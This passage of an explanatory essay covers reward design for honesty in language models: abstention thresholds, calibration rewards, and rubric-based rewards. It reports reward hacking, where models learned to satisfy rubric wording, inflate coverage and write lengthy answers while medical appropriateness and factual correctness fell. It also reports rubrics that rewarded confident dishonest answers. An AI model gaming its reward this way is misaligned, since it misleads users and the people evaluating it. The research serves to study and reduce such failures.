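p − λ × (1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

The earlier bridge example scored a wrong date at −3, which makes the threshold for answering 75%. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 by giving a date, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 90% it would average 0.6 and should answer. A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%, and with no penalty the model should always guess. *TruthRL* (2025) likewise argues for separating abstentions from errors.

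These rewards have side effects. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) warns that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to answer them. Rewarding only calibration is worse. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), two such rewards cut one small model's calibration error from 0.51 to about 0.05 or less, but also cut its accuracy from 9% to zero. A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. Rewarding correctness and calibration together, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave better results on both than several methods that concentrated on calibration.

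### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric, a written list of specific criteria, extends this kind of scoring to questions without a single correct answer. An expert or an AI model writes criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight, which is negative for faults. An AI judge marks every criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

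reward = (weights of good features present + weights of faults avoided) / total of all weights

where a fault's weight counts as a positive number.

For the earlier question about last night's council vote, a rubric might give 5 points for admitting ignorance, 2 for suggesting where to look, 1 for a friendly tone and 4 for not inventing a result. A friendly answer that admits ignorance but doesn't suggest where to look earns 10 of the 12 points, or 0.83. A friendly answer that invents a vote and suggests checking the council's website earns 3, or 0.25.

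The criteria can also target honesty by itself. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, includes an honesty scale from 1 to 5 that an AI judge applied to each answer. A confident answer gets 5 if it is correct and 1 if it is entirely wrong, an unconfident answer gets 4 or 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. For a model that is right with probability p, the average score is 1 + 4p for a confident answer and 2 + 2p for an unconfident one. Abstaining therefore scores highest when p is below 50% and answering confidently scores highest when p is above 50%, so a simple hedge is never the best choice. Even a scale designed for honesty can thus discourage a model from telling users that it is 60% sure. The judge also has to know whether the answer is correct, so the scale doesn't solve the problem of errors that nobody sees.

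*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the usual reward for checkable tasks as a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer is correct. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with training on a judge's overall scores. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics with checkable rewards worked better than either alone.

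Rubrics look less impressive when compared with other baselines. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training raised a small model's average on seven tests from 39.2 to 45.6, while training it to imitate example answers raised the average to 45.0.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports a serious failure in medical advice. Its coverage score measures how well answers meet detailed criteria like those used in training. Its appropriateness score uses criteria that doctors agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

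| Small model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum wrote answers four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. Cutting its answers by 42% didn't raise their appropriateness, so length alone was not the problem. Before training, the researchers had edited the model's answers to see how the changes affected the reward. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

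The same thing can happen to honesty. If the council rubric also had ten one-point criteria for background details, the short honest answer would earn 10 of 22 points, while an answer that invented a vote but included all the background would earn 13. The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to put criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

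This brings rubrics closer to the limit on harm in Safe RLHF, but the group scores are still added together. If the council rubric had one group for honesty and another for everything else, the answer with the invented vote would still win by 13 points to 9. A developer who regards honesty as a must-be property would need to withhold the whole reward from any answer that invents a result. Even the improved medical model still scored well below the untrained one for appropriateness, though the untrained model missed most of the detailed criteria. The damage does not appear in every domain, since AI judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum in writing and open-ended dialogue.

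Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason why rubrics give accuracy little weight. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or getting facts right. A rubric writer can list ten facts that a good answer should mention, but not every falsehood it might contain. Must-be properties such as not inventing facts and not sounding too sure are mostly about what an answer leaves out. Rubric writers can therefore undervalue them much as satisfied users do, because nothing draws their attention to errors that are absent.

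After training with a strong AI judge, their medical model beat the original on 85.8% of prompts when judges used the rubric. When similar judges compared the answers without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The judges without a rubric may have blind spots too, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal with different judges.

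With a weaker judge, the model also learned to satisfy the wording of a criterion without its meaning. In the medical training, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly credited criteria at first and 65% later. The weaker judge accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims that the answer never stated, or accepted statements that were merely on the same topic. A stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of learning by leaving out random criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

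AI models can also write rubrics that reward dishonesty. Qin and colleagues asked 11 models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question required a single probability, without hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no trials of whether it prevents infection. One model's rubric gave 15 points for expressing no doubt and 20 for the answer "0.0%". An AI attacker that wrote "0.0%" scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

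Across 150 such questions, attackers found a dishonest answer that scored at least as high as the honest one for 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. On 45 harder questions, the rate was zero for rubrics based on a checked statement of what the evidence allowed and at least 36% for the others. These rates are uncertain, because one rose from 33% to 76% when a different AI model judged which answers were dishonest. Still, the zero rate suggests that rubrics can reward honesty when their writer knows what an honest answer would contain.

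Instructions to be honest can also affect style. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to be honest made them use "rather than" more often. Raters and reward models also favoured the phrase, perhaps because ruling out an alternative makes a claim look careful. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers became more honest, so developers who use such instructions should directly test their effect on accuracy and calibration.

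### Who chooses the criteria

Each of these remedies gives more power to whoever writes the rules. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and leave the question of how to reach agreement to future work. DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow's rules preliminary and said better ones would need expert input on many topics.

The case for overriding users' choices is strongest when someone else bears the harm, as with the hidden phone software, or when users can't see an error they would probably have rejected. It is weaker for flattery, because a user who knowingly wants it can reasonably ask why the company's view of good advice should count for more than their own.

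There are also practical reasons to be cautious about overriding ratings. Users know what they need an answer for, and the rule's author doesn't. A company has its own interests, since a harmful answer can bring a lawsuit while a needless refusal usually hurts only the user. A mistaken rule affects everyone who asks that kind of question, whereas raters' individual mistakes at least partly cancel out. When only the user is at risk and the facts are in plain view, these objections seem to me to outweigh the case for overriding them.

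Users could instead help set the criteria. Wojtowicz and colleagues had people choose between options, then showed them in plain words what a preference model had inferred and let them correct it. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the corrections helped the model predict later choices. Someone who keeps picking flattering replies could similarly read "prefers answers that take your side" and delete it. Predicting later choices would then be the wrong test of success, because that person might keep picking flattery even after asking the assistant to stop.
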